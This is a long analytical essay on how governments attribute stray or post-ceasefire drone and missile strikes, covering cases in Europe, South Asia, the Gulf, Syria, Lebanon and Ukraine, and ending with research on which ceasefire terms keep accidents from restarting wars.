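Governments mostly based their first judgement on what they already believed about the drone's owner. Estonia gave Ukraine the benefit of the doubt 39 times, while Poland never gave it to Russia. This difference is partly justified, because a country that receives weapons from NATO has little to gain by attacking NATO members, so a Ukrainian drone in Estonia is more likely to be an accident than a Russian one. But Romania, which distrusts Russia as much as Poland does, called a stray Russian drone accidental in 2025 and did not call the Galați crash a deliberate attack on Romania. The number of drones probably explains part of the difference between Romania and Poland, since Romania was judging single aircraft that came from an attack just across the river and Poland was judging about twenty at once.

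Several governments have treated such incidents as reckless, rather than as accidents or deliberate attacks. Rutte over Poland and Miruță over Galați both held Russia responsible for recklessness without having to show what it had intended. A government that wants to react firmly and avoid a war can expel a consul or move air defences in response to recklessness, whereas an accusation of deliberate attack creates pressure to answer with force. Poland did accuse Russia of a deliberate attack, but still responded only with diplomacy and defence. Its membership of an alliance allowed it to take substantial action without retaliating.

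Evidence that the affected country could check for itself mattered more than explanations from the other side. Pakistan based its decision on a crater and an unarmed missile, before India had commented. Romania identified the Geran-2 from its parts while Putin was still blaming Ukraine. Ukraine's quick apologies surely helped its relations with the Baltic states, but those were already friendly, and India's long silence did not lead to retaliation. Since none of these incidents ended in war, comparing them can't show whether a prompt explanation prevents war. They do suggest that a slow explanation leaves lasting suspicion, as it did in Pakistan.

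Chance largely determined how much harm these incidents did, and the amount of harm mattered a great deal. The tanks at Rēzekne were empty, the drone at Auvere hit a chimney, and the BrahMos crossed airspace that airliners were using but landed where it killed nobody. A charge that fully detonated on top of an occupied apartment block caused only minor injuries. South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor Preventing Nuclear War in South Asia* argues that luck as well as restraint kept the BrahMos accident from becoming a crisis. Sikorski's remark about a tougher response suggests that luck has mattered in Europe too.

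### The incidents nobody counts

The public learned of the BrahMos accident because Pakistan announced it. If the missile had come down in the Indian part of the Thar desert, India might never have mentioned it. Governments have reasons to conceal errors that embarrass them or reveal what their radars can detect, and some errors go unnoticed. Estonia's radars, for example, detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. In August 2026 Estonians found drone wreckage near Aakre, and the authorities still do not know when the drone arrived.

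The missing cases could bias the evidence in either direction. Most are probably harmless strays, and counting them would make the average error look less dangerous. But governments also have strong reasons to hide occasions when they nearly retaliated by mistake, and counting a few of those would make errors look considerably worse. For example, Pakistan reportedly prepared a strike in 2022 but has never confirmed this in detail. If the reports are true, the accident looks much more dangerous.

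Even a complete list of incidents that ended quietly would be weak evidence about the risk from a serious one. Suppose one stray weapon in twenty kills a large number of people, and the victim's government retaliates militarily after one in five of those incidents. Each stray weapon then carries a 1% chance of retaliation, yet there is an 82% chance that twenty in a row pass without any. If the risk were ten times smaller, that chance would be 98%. Twenty peaceful outcomes are therefore almost as likely under the higher risk as under the lower one. With forty, the figures would be 67% and 96%, still too close for a government to tell which risk it faces.

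## Ceasefire cases: drone strikes after the fighting was meant to stop

Unlike in the peacetime cases, the two armies in a ceasefire have been fighting until days or even hours before. Their launch crews are still in position, and each side half expects the other to violate the ceasefire. A drone strike after the ceasefire takes effect therefore looks like a decision to resume fighting, although it may have other causes.

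### Four explanations for a late strike

The drone may already have been in flight when the truce began. Its crew may have launched it afterwards because nobody had told them to stop. It may have malfunctioned and attacked something its operators never meant it to attack. Or someone who knew about the truce may have ordered the strike. Different evidence supports each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
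|---|---|---|
| Already in flight | A recorded launch before the truce | An arrival later than the longest possible flight |
| Unit without the order | Dated orders or intercepted messages, and firing that stops once the order arrives | A record of the crew acknowledging the order |
| Malfunction | Wreckage or flight data that reveal a fault | Stored target coordinates that match what the drone hit |
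| Deliberate | A claim of responsibility, an intercepted command, or a demand tied to the attack | A launch before the truce, or a drone that left its planned route |

Outsiders can usually check only the timing of a strike. Radar crews and residents know when a drone arrived, and its speed and range limit how long it could have been flying. The army that fired it holds the evidence about orders. A government that wants one last strike can deliberately delay the order to stop, so its leaders may be responsible even if the unit never received that order.

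If both sides have stopped launching drones, a one-way attack drone that arrives three days into a truce can hardly be an error, because somebody had to launch it. Errors are more likely in a partial truce, where armies keep attacking some targets but promise to spare others.

### The Gulf on 8 April 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded with strikes on Israel and on Gulf states that host American forces. Trump gave Iran until 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. That evening he announced a two-week ceasefire, which Pakistan had helped to mediate. The agreement came an hour before the deadline according to Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE*, and 90 minutes before it according to Mint's *Iran's IRGC denies attacking Gulf States as Kuwait condemns aggression* (2026). That was between 1:30 and 2:00 a.m. in Kuwait.

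The Kuwaiti military said that an intense wave of Iranian drones began at eight, about six hours later (Arab News, *UAE, Kuwait face Iranian missile barrage hours after truce takes effect*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia also reported attacks. An Israeli military spokesperson said that Iran had fired at Israel too after the truce took effect (Phillips, *Trump’s Iran ceasefire rocked within hours amid reported missile, drone attacks*, 2026).

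All the counts below come from the governments under attack. The New Arab's *Mapping the attacks on the Gulf since the US-Iran ceasefire* (2026) collected many of them. The higher Kuwaiti figure and the Saudi figure are from Phillips. The counts may not all cover the same hours.

| Country | Missiles and drones | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 28 drones; in a second count, 42 drones and 4 ballistic missiles | Severe damage to oil, power and desalination plants |
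| UAE | 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones | A fire at the Habshan gas complex and at least one death |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 drones | Damage to a pumping station on the East-West oil pipeline |
| Qatar | 7 missiles and drones | Four people hurt by debris, in Arab News' account |
| Bahrain | Several drones | Two people hurt and several houses damaged |

The pipeline was Saudi Arabia's only route for exporting oil while the Strait of Hormuz was shut. A Saudi official said the damage cut the pipeline's flow by 700,000 barrels a day.

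Iranian media reported attacks too, describing explosions at an oil refinery on Lavan island and a strike on Sirri island hours after the ceasefire began. Israel denied responsibility, and nobody else claimed it.

The next day the UAE detected no missiles or drones from Iran. Kuwait announced that it had gone 24 hours without an Iranian attack, but drones struck again that evening. Kuwait's foreign ministry blamed Iran and "its proxies, including factions, militias, and armed groups loyal to it". Mint reports that the strike damaged a National Guard site but caused no casualties, while The New Arab reports one death.

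### Three accounts of who fired and why

American officials blamed broken communications. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said Iran should find a carrier pigeon to tell its troops in remote places to stop shooting. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’* (2026), he presented the late strikes as a sign of how badly the war had damaged Iran's command system. Washington Examiner's *Hegseth touts ‘overwhelming victory’ in Iran as military takes backseat during ceasefire* reports that he also thought Iran's decentralised structure made its field commanders hard to reach. RBC-Ukraine's *Iran attacks US allies just hours after ceasefire* (2026) reports that an Al Jazeera correspondent, Malik Traina, similarly suggested "a loose chain" in the command.

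Hegseth was claiming a great victory that day, so an enemy with a shattered command suited his argument. But Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said much the same five weeks earlier. Asked about attacks on Oman, which had mediated for Iran, he said they were "not our choice" and that military units were isolated and following general instructions given in advance (Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently*, 2026). Two days later, Iran's General Staff denied that any strike on Oman had taken place, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict*. Araghchi also had a reason to distance his government from an attack on a friendly state, so his remark is suggestive but not conclusive.

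Iran itself never used this explanation for 8 April. Late on 9 April the Revolutionary Guards said that Iran's armed forces had launched nothing at any country during the ceasefire, and that if the reported attacks had happened, Israel or the United States had carried them out. They offered no evidence. In Mint's version the denial covers missiles and drones, but Orinoco Tribune's *IRGC*, which reprints the text from Iran's Press TV, mentions only missiles. This may only be a difference in translation.

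The day before, Iranian state television had reported that missile and drone attacks on the UAE and Kuwait took place "a few hours after" the attack on Lavan, a report that fits poorly with the denial. Arab News and RBC-Ukraine both treat it as an admission of retaliation. The quoted sentence gives only the order of events, but it doesn't suggest that anyone other than Iran had fired.

The third account is that Iran attacked deliberately. On the day of the strikes, the *Middle East Overview* (2026) from ACLED, which records political violence around the world, described them as a response to the bombing of Lavan. Eight days later, ACLED's *United behind the ceasefire even as divisions loom* (2026) said the main motive was Lebanon, where Israel was still fighting the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah. According to that report, Iran was making a final attempt to extend the truce to the whole region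 and showing the Gulf states that it could still reach their oil. ACLED calls the attack on the Saudi pipeline network the largest coordinated attack on oil infrastructure since the war began.

A few slow drones may have been launched before the truce, but most of what Kuwait reported was not. Kuwait City is less than 200 kilometres from Iran, so a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour gets there in little more than an hour. A drone that left before the announcement and arrived after eight would have had to fly more than 1,000 kilometres. A ballistic missile reaches the UAE from Iran in minutes, so any that arrived later in the morning were launched well after the truce began. Malfunction is even less plausible than early launch as a general explanation, because faults don't send dozens of weapons to power stations and pipelines, and no government suggested it.

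The two remaining explanations are that some units had not received the ceasefire order and that the attack was deliberate. Suppose, with invented figures, that Iran had 50 launch units and that each had a 95% chance of receiving the order within six hours. The chance that at least one had missed it would be 92%, so some late firing is normal. If the failures were independent, the chance that ten or more had missed it would be only about one in 6,000. An attack on five countries therefore suggests either a failure high in the chain of command or a deliberate decision. The targeting of Saudi Arabia's one remaining export route makes a decision more likely. But the general instructions that Araghchi described could have included a list of energy targets to attack if the Americans carried out Trump's threats. Units that had lost contact could then have attacked in a coordinated way without a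 new order from Tehran.

### Why the truce survived

Most of the damage was done to countries that were not parties to the truce. It was up to the United States to decide whether to resume the war, and its government treated the attacks as early problems that would pass. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that ceasefires are "fragile by nature" and take time to come into full effect. She compared this one to the truce that ended the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, which was violated in its first hours but then held for eight months. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to say whether Iranian attacks had continued.

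Hegseth's carrier pigeon story was useful whether or not it was true, because it gave Iran an excuse that Iran did not have to accept. In Leys's imagined crisis over a Turkish jet, a malfunction similarly gave Washington a reason to avoid a war it did not want. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, was as tactful as Hegseth, referring to violations "at few places" without naming anyone and asking all sides for restraint.

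The Gulf states had stayed out of the fighting, and on 9 April their regional body, the Gulf Cooperation Council, welcomed the ceasefire. ACLED argues that the strikes gave Saudi Arabia more reason to want calm because they exposed how vulnerable its oil exports were. Iran also dropped its demand about Lebanon for the time being and sent negotiators to Islamabad that weekend. If the attacks had continued for a week or killed many Americans, Hegseth's explanation would have been much harder to defend.

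### From the May strikes to the end of the truce

The Islamabad talks failed, but Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April. In early May he tried to reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and Iran attacked American warships and commercial vessels, according to The Week's *US-Iran truce teeters after Trump’s Hormuz push*. The UAE and Oman reported strikes on their territory, which Tehran neither confirmed nor denied. On 10 May a drone started a small fire on a cargo ship off Qatar. The UAE said it had shot down two Iranian drones the same day, and Kuwait reported hostile drones without saying where they came from. Nobody was hurt and nobody immediately claimed responsibility, according to Gambrell and Magdy's (2026) *Shaky Iran war ceasefire tested again as drone hits cargo ship*.

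A more serious incident followed on 3 June, when an explosion wrecked part of a passenger terminal at Kuwait's main airport, two days after the building had reopened. The explosion killed an Indian national and wounded 63 people. Kuwait said Iranian drones had targeted the terminal. The Revolutionary Guards said they had not fired at the airport and that an American-made interceptor had damaged the building after missing Iranian missiles. Central Command called this account false and described the incident as a "deliberate, calculated and unjustified attack". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kuwait says Iranian drones hit airport and killed 1* notes that neither side provided further information.

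Machine error is more plausible here than on 8 April. Iran admitted firing at the American Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain and at American sites in another country at about that time, and Kuwait said that it had destroyed more than a dozen missiles and a similar number of drones. A drone aimed at an American base could have missed, and so could an interceptor. The American military said that two Iranian missiles had fallen apart on their way to Kuwait, so some weapons did fail that day. Iran's account also blames machine error, but by the other side's machine. The remains of a drone are easy to tell from those of an interceptor, so a published analysis of the fragments, like Romania's after Galați, might have shown which it was.

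Kuwait expelled two Iranian diplomats. Asked whether the ceasefire was still in place, Trump replied flippantly that ceasefires in the region meant "shooting in a more moderate manner". The truce could outlast so many strikes because both governments tolerated some violence as long as the talks continued.

Four days after the airport explosion, an American Apache helicopter went down over the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump said that Iran had shot it down. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Iran was not behind the attack and had not deliberately targeted the helicopter. He added that such incidents could happen unintentionally in a tense atmosphere, so he may have been leaving open the possibility that Iran had hit it by accident. The United States carried out limited strikes on Iranian military sites on 9 June anyway. An American official told CNN that the strikes were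 a warning and that Washington did not expect them to derail the talks, according to Iran International's *Araghchi to US* (2026). The talks continued, and the two presidents signed an interim agreement eight days after the strikes.

The agreement broke down over shipping. Iran claimed the right to manage traffic through the strait (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After a drone hit a tanker on 27 June, American forces struck Iranian drone stores, radars and coastal surveillance sites (*Iran Claims Sole Control Of Hormuz Strait As Truce Frays*). On 7 July attackers hit three tankers. The United States struck Iran again, and the Revolutionary Guards announced attacks on American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, which Reuters called the latest blow to the ceasefire. On 8 July Trump declared the agreement over (Burke and Tamsut, *Iran war*, 2026) and warned of more strikes (Gambrell and Kim, *‘We’ll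 probably hit them hard again’*, 2026). By 14 July the United States had restored its blockade of Iranian ports (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. restores blockade on Iran after its attacks on ships*, 2026).

The historian Max Boot (2026), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the collapse to Iran's attacks on merchant ships. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told ETV Bharat (2026) that both sides were negotiating the agreement's fine print "through the use of force", because the text had left so much ambiguous. The two accounts differ on who was to blame, but in both, governments chose to use force. No party said that a drone had hit a tanker by mistake.

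### What Iran claims and what it denies

In their April statement, the Revolutionary Guards said Iran would "boldly announce" any target it hit, so an attack it had not announced was not Iranian. The record since then is mixed. Iran announced its attacks on the Fifth Fleet in June and on American bases in July. In November it said it had struck American drone and missile sites at Kuwait's Ali Al Salem base, as *Iran fires at Kuwait, widening strikes after US hit Iranian island* (2026) reports. But it said nothing about the May strikes on the UAE and Oman. In August, when the UAE accused Iran of firing two ballistic missiles, Iran rejected the claim and warned of "false-flag operations", attacks that one state stages so that another gets the blame (Press TV's *Iran rejects UAE’s missile claim, warns of ‘false-flag operations’* (2026)).

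The drone attack that killed two Italian technicians in Kuwait on 26 November came eight days after the announced strike on Ali Al Salem and long after the interim agreement had collapsed. Italy's foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, told the Italian Senate that several Iranian-made drones had targeted Kuwaiti military installations, including the air defence station where the men worked. Kuwait's defence ministry said its forces had intercepted hostile drones and that falling shrapnel had hit the site, according to BOL News' *Two Italian technicians killed in Kuwait drone attack*. According to the same report, Tajani added that several pro-Iranian militias operate in the region. Iran's military spokesman denied involvement and blamed Israel and the United States without offering evidence (The New Indian Express' *Two Italians killed in drone attack in Kuwait* (2026)).

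Khaleej Times' *Two Italians killed in attack on Kuwait site, Iran denies involvement* (2026) reports that Araghchi offered Kuwait a joint investigation. The value of such an offer depends on what Iran would let investigators inspect. Wreckage in Kuwait can show who built a drone, but Iran supplies drones to allied groups, so investigators would also need launch records or radar tracks to determine who fired it.

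Iran tends to announce attacks on American forces and deny those that hit Gulf civilians or infrastructure. It may be claiming the attacks it wants credit for and lying about the others to avoid blame. It may also be telling the truth, if it aimed only at American bases and other people or stray weapons caused the rest of the damage. The number of weapons and the choice of targets in the April attacks make the first explanation more likely. But the pattern proves very little about a single explosion, such as the one at the airport.

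### A drone or an ammunition accident in Syria

On 20 January 2026, Syria's government announced a four-day ceasefire with the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the Kurdish-led force that had controlled the country's north-east. The same day, an unidentified drone struck two positions of the SDF and its police in the city of Qamishli, less than ten minutes apart. A security official told Shafaq News that the drone was "likely Turkish" (*Unidentified drone hits SDF sites in Syria's Qamishli despite ceasefire*). Turkey was not a party to the ceasefire. If the official was right, the strike was deliberate, but neither signatory had violated the ceasefire. A commander under attack could easily overlook that possibility.

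The next day an explosion killed seven Syrian soldiers at a base they had captured. The army command said an SDF drone had hit troops guarding explosives there, and called the attack a dangerous escalation. The SDF denied any attack and said the soldiers had caused the blast by carelessly moving ammunition. It also accused the army of attacks in several other places. UNN's *Syria accuses Kurdish forces of truce violation over drone attack* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives both versions.

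Both accounts are plausible. A small drone can set off a large store of explosives, and troops who take over an unfamiliar arsenal do have accidents. A drone strike should leave traces that an accident would not, such as parts of a motor, battery or camera, though a large secondary explosion may destroy or scatter them. The army controlled the site and therefore the evidence. The government was already threatening to storm the last two major cities under Kurdish control if the SDF rejected its terms, and it could have used the explosion as a pretext. Instead, the two sides extended the truce when the four days ran out.

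### The drone launch that Israel's army did not report

On 29 July 2026 the Israeli military accused Hezbollah of a "blatant violation" of the ceasefire in Lebanon that had taken effect in June. It said the group had fired a drone at an Israeli vehicle in the strip of southern Lebanon that Israel occupies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Army Accuses Hezbollah of Truce Violation, Launching Drone in South Lebanon* (2026). Yehoshua's *Hezbollah violated ceasefire with FPV drone strike on IDF force, military confirms* (2026) apparently describes the same attack, reporting that the drone struck an engineering vehicle and hurt nobody. A pilot steers an FPV (first-person-view) drone using its onboard camera, so a person usually chooses what it hits.

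Israel's Northern Command did not respond immediately. According to Yehoshua's sources in the command, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, reprimanded the command's head, Rafi Milo. Zamir ordered the command to answer any further attack of this kind by hitting Hezbollah at once, without waiting for the government's guidance. The army later used about 700 tons of explosives to destroy a large underground Hezbollah command complex, with the prime minister's prior approval.

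On 5 August a bomb in a booby-trapped building killed two Israeli reservists, the first Israeli soldiers to die in Lebanon since the truce began. The military called it a violation and wanted a forceful response, but the government allowed only limited strikes. Investigators were still trying to establish whether someone had planted the bomb before or after the ceasefire began. Like a drone already in flight when a truce starts, a bomb planted earlier can kill after the fighting is meant to stop, but it can remain a danger for months. Investigators also asked whether Hezbollah members had set it off knowing that soldiers were nearby, which would mean they decided to attack during the truce, even if the bomb was planted before it.

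A day or two later, Hezbollah launched another FPV drone at Israeli troops, causing no harm. On Milo's orders, the army did not report the attack, and confirmed it only after the news site Ynet asked. Yehoshua doesn't give Milo's reason. Milo may have wanted to protect details of the operation, since military officials also asked that no more be released. But Zamir's instruction required an immediate strike after any acknowledged attack, so a general who thought that strike unwise would have had a strong reason to keep the attack quiet.

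### Keeping quiet to avoid retaliation

Leaders often retaliate partly because their own public and their enemy both know they were attacked. If the public doesn't know, a government can hold back without looking weak. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots during the Korean War, and officials in Washington who knew kept silent, partly because they feared the public would demand a wider war.

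A government can partly conceal an attack by announcing it without saying who did it, as Kuwait did on 10 May. It did so again on 18 November, when its military reported hostile drones without saying they were Iranian, according to Gulf News' *US warplanes struck Iran missile site on Qeshm Island*. Iran removed any doubt by claiming the attack. Kuwait may not have known at the time who sent the drones, but the omission let it decide later how strongly to react. Central Command's refusal to comment on 8 April had a similar effect.

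Keeping an incident quiet would suit a genuine machine error particularly well. A stray drone that lands in a field during a truce gives neither government a reason to fight unless somebody publicises it, and the two armies could discuss it privately. Governments cannot keep an incident quiet once there are deaths, burning refineries or witnesses with phones, so this works mostly for the least dangerous incidents.

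Staying silent about an attack also has drawbacks. A side that is deliberately testing a truce may read silence as permission and send a larger drone next time. If journalists uncover the incident, as they did in Israel, the government has to explain both the attack and the cover-up. Soldiers who aren't told about a new threat also can't protect themselves from it.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

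On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes with missiles, aircraft and drones, the Pakistani army's head of operations telephoned his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time. They agreed to stop all firing at 17:00. That evening residents of Srinagar and Jammu, in Indian-administered Kashmir, heard explosions, and Indian officials reported drones. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, accused Pakistan of repeated violations and said Indian forces were responding. Pakistan's foreign ministry said Pakistan was committed to the ceasefire, accused India of violations in some areas, and proposed that commanders settle any problems by talking.

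The truce held. Most short-range drones in the air at the time of the call could have come down in the 85 minutes before the deadline, so they explain little of what people heard hours later. It is more plausible that orders reached some of the hundreds of posts along the front late, or that local commanders fired deliberately because they wanted the last shot. Neither government claimed that one of its drones had malfunctioned. The two heads of operations, who had used a hotline to stop the fighting, spoke again on 12 May. India had failed to use a hotline in 2022 to explain the stray BrahMos.

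### Russia and Ukraine

President Putin announced a 30-hour Easter truce on 19 April 2025, and Zelenskyy said Ukraine would match whatever Russia did. Zelenskyy later reported 2,935 Russian violations on Easter Sunday, including more than 950 drone attacks. Russia's defence ministry said Ukraine had fired on Russian positions 444 times and carried out more than 900 drone attacks.

Putin declared another truce for 8 to 10 May 2025, around the anniversary of the Soviet victory in the Second World War. Ukraine never accepted it, having asked for 30 days. By noon on the first day, Ukraine's foreign minister had accused Russia of 734 violations. Russia accused Ukraine of more than 14,000 over the three days. Without neutral observers or an agreed definition of a violation, one side may count every shell and the other every bombardment, so nobody can compare the totals.

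No one could identify a machine error from figures like these. If one drone attack in a hundred came from a fault or a late order, nine or ten of the 950 that Zelenskyy reported would have been unintended, and removing them would have changed nothing. A single error can threaten a truce only if the truce is otherwise quiet. These truces also had fixed end times, so they would have ended without any strike. The ceasefire of May 2026 had a fixed end time too. After it ended, Ukrainian officials said that Russian attacks had killed six people in the Dnipropetrovsk region.

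The partial truce of March 2025 was more exposed to real errors. Both sides were supposed to spare energy sites for 30 days but went on launching drones at other targets every night. A navigation fault could send a drone meant for a permitted target into a forbidden one, breaking the agreement by accident. But throughout the truce, Russia and Ukraine accused each other of deliberate violations. When a gas metering station at Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region, caught fire on 21 March, Russia said Ukrainian troops had blown it up. Ukraine's general staff said the Russians had shelled it themselves.

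### Has a machine error broken a ceasefire?

No independent investigator has shown that any of these strikes was a machine error, and none of the ceasefires ended because of one. Of these truces, only the one between the United States and Iran collapsed under drone and missile attacks, in July 2026, and the two countries were fighting over who controlled a strait. Fighting between them later resumed. On 31 August the UAE intercepted what it said was an Iranian drone, a day after American forces had struck an Iranian island and Iran had fired missiles at American sites in Jordan (PBS (2026)).

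The absence of proven errors is weak evidence that errors are rare, because nobody independent has published a full investigation of any of these strikes, covering wreckage, flight data and orders. The strikes are better evidence of how governments respond. On 8 April more than a hundred missiles and drones struck or threatened five countries, almost certainly on somebody's orders, and the truce still held for three months. A single stray drone would have tested the truce much less, at least between two governments that wanted to keep talking.

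When accused, Iran blamed Israel, the United States and an American interceptor, and the SDF blamed careless soldiers. Apart from Gharibabadi's vague remark about the helicopter, no government or armed group said that its own weapon had gone wrong. A government that claims an error has to admit that its own weapon broke the truce, and the other side may not believe that it was an accident. A government whose drone really did malfunction might therefore prefer to deny everything, and investigators would then have to discover the error without its help.

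## Statistics on ceasefires: which terms keep accidents from restarting a war

Negotiators can decide in advance who will investigate a strike, how far apart the armies must stay, and what the side that was hit may do while it waits for the findings. Political scientists have compared past ceasefires to see whether such terms make peace last. Much of this research builds on the work of Virginia Page Fortna of Columbia University, especially her article *Scraps of Paper* (2003) and her book *Peace Time* (2004). Her data end in 1997, before drone strikes became common, but they cover the older problem of soldiers firing without orders from the capital.

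### Why accidents threaten a ceasefire

A ceasefire depends on reciprocity, as Fortna explains in *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004). Each side holds its fire as long as the other does, and the threat of retaliation deters both from cheating. That threat also makes accidents dangerous, because if troops stray over the line or a unit fires without permission, the other side shoots back and the fighting escalates. Leaders who suspect a mistake may still think that holding back is too risky, particularly if their public knows about the incident.

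Fortna identifies three mechanisms by which an agreement can help:

- It can change incentives, for instance with a buffer zone that makes a surprise attack harder, or with observers whose reports would cost an attacker foreign support.
- It can reduce uncertainty about intentions. A government that is planning an attack has more reason to refuse inspectors than one that isn't, so letting them in is a credible signal.
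- It can control accidents, by keeping soldiers apart and by giving officers a way to settle an incident before it spreads.

Fortna thinks peacekeepers may help most by controlling accidents. After a shooting, they meet the local commanders and arrange for the firing to stop without making either side look weak. Governments can also file formal complaints for peacekeepers to investigate, which gives leaders an option between ignoring an incident and answering it with force.

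### What Fortna found

Fortna studied 48 ceasefires between pairs of states that had been at war, from 1946 to 1997. She counted a ceasefire as failed if the same two states fought another full-scale war, which happened in 21 cases. She recorded the terms of each agreement and rated its overall strength on one objective and one subjective measure. Peace tended to last longer under stronger agreements, even when she accounted for how decisively the war had ended, how destructive it had been, and how powerful each side was.

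*Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, summarises her findings on individual terms. A demilitarised zone is a strip of land that neither army may enter.

| Term | How peace fared |
|---|---|
| Demilitarised zone separating troops by 2 km or more | Almost always lasted |
| Partial or limited demilitarised zone | Broke down every time |
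| Joint commission with members from both sides | Tended to last |
| Continuing talks under an outside mediator | Higher risk of another war |
| Detailed rather than vague agreement | Tended to last longer |
| Withdrawal to the pre-war line | Unstable |
| Confidence-building measures | Too few cases to judge |

After the war of 1965, Indian and Pakistani troops stood less than 30 yards apart in some places, and fighting resumed. Mediated talks probably have a poor record because mediators tend to stay where the quarrel is worst, not because they cause wars. A similar bias could affect any other row of the table.

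The clearest effect sizes are for peacekeeping. With other conditions held equal, the presence of peacekeepers cut the risk of another war by more than 85%. Unarmed monitors alone cut it by 85%, and armed peacekeepers by 90%. If two states have a 10% chance of returning to war each year, the chance of another war within ten years is 65%. Cutting the yearly risk by 85%, to 1.5%, reduces the ten-year chance to 14%.

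The number of peacekeepers made no measurable difference. Unarmed observers can't stop an army, so their large effect fits the idea that they work mainly by providing information and settling incidents. But Fortna warns that statistics cannot show which mechanism was responsible. Her results support using monitors and joint commissions to keep the peace, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from containing accidents.

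### Were the strong terms only agreed where peace was easy?

Perhaps governments accept monitors and buffer zones only when they already intend to keep the peace. The terms would then reflect that intention and have no effect of their own.

Peacekeeping shows a large benefit when similar cases are compared, but the raw figures make it look harmful. War resumed in more than half of the cases with peacekeepers and in only a fifth of those without. Fortna explains that peacekeepers go where they are most needed, as police go to neighbourhoods with more crime. They were more likely to arrive after a war that ended in a draw, and new missions were more likely between evenly matched opponents. Both conditions make peace harder to keep. The pattern isn't uniform, since armed missions were less common between neighbours, and new missions of any kind were less common after wars that had threatened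 a state's survival. On balance, though, peacekeepers seem to have had the harder cases. In *Peace Time*, Fortna finds something similar for agreements in general, with states usually investing more in peace when it is most difficult.

This answers the objection for measurable conditions, but not for intentions. Peacekeepers need the consent of both sides, and by Fortna's own reasoning a government that plans to attack is less willing to give it. Some of the 85% may therefore reflect which governments consent. She acknowledges that a better method would jointly estimate where peacekeepers go and what they achieve, but she could not find the variable it requires, one that influences deployment but not the prospects for peace. The sample is also small, with only 21 failures for about ten control variables, and 19 of the 48 cases come from the Arab-Israeli wars. The direction of the effect is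 more believable than its exact size.

Other researchers have challenged the findings on agreements. According to Charap and colleagues, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter expanded the sample to 188 ceasefires between 1914 and 2001 and found that the overall strength of an agreement had no effect on how long peace lasted, but that on-site verification and aerial surveillance did. In a study of 125 territorial disputes, Mattes found that mutual inspections of forces helped.

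Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, used Fortna's cases. They accept that strong agreements can make cooperation easier, but argue that no design will stop a state from fighting again if it expects to win better terms. They also find that ceasefires are more fragile when outsiders force them on the two sides. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) notes that some studies find that outside pressure shortens peace and others find no effect.

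These criticisms mostly concern wars that a government chooses. If one side wants to resume fighting, a joint commission will only delay it. Terms for handling accidents are useful when both sides would rather keep the truce, and a finding that agreements fail to stop determined aggressors is not evidence against these terms in that situation.

### Violations are a poor guide to collapse

Ceasefires can survive a great many violations, so a single stray drone is not necessarily a serious threat to one. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran a civilian monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine until 2022. It recorded hundreds and sometimes thousands of violations a day, according to Verjee and Sticher's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which the mission monitored, never stopped the fighting for long, but they ended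 with a deliberate Russian invasion rather than an incident that escalated. Research that Charap and colleagues review suggests that even a violated ceasefire can reduce violence in the longer term.

The consequences of a ceasefire violation depend partly on its purpose. A side may break the rules to send a message or to test how the other will react, which is different from a local clash. Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas signed their revised peace agreement in November 2016 even though two guerrillas had died in an encounter with the army shortly before. The FARC's chief negotiator said the two had been on their way to a demobilisation zone, but the army disputed this.

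To estimate how often accidents restart wars, researchers would need to know the cause of each violation, but Fortna's data record whether a new war broke out, not what set it off. The data also leave out smaller relapses. Ethiopia and Somalia fought again in February 1987, after years of border clashes with no peacekeepers present, but only about 300 people died, so the case counts as continued peace. A week of retaliation set off by a stray drone would probably not appear in such data either.

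Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo compiled the much larger Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset, which covers more than 2,000 ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 2020, including unilateral declarations and informal deals. But each entry describes a ceasefire, and a study of machine errors needs a record of each incident, with the type of weapon and the result of any investigation. Fortna also argues that civil wars differ from wars between states, because the two sides have to settle fundamental political questions to live in one country.

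Therefore, nobody can use these two datasets to calculate the chance that a drone error will end a truce. A monitoring mission could make this calculation possible by recording the cause of every incident in a standard form, with "unknown" as an allowed answer.

### What a buffer zone does against a drone

A buffer zone keeps nervous soldiers out of each other's range and gives warning of an attack. Both benefits shrink when the weapon can fly over the zone:

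| Width of zone | Time to cross on foot at 5 km/h | Time to cross by drone at 180 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 24 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 30 km | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| 180 km | 36 hours | 1 hour |

A 2 km zone, which worked in Fortna's cases, would give less than a minute's warning of a drone. Charap and colleagues accept that a zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider than past ones, and note that some towns lie beside the front. A wide zone would still help against short-range drones, though no feasible zone would protect against a drone that flies 1,500 km. If each army kept its launch crews 25 km from the line, a Molniya drone with a declared range of 40 km could not reach the other side's crews, whatever its software did.

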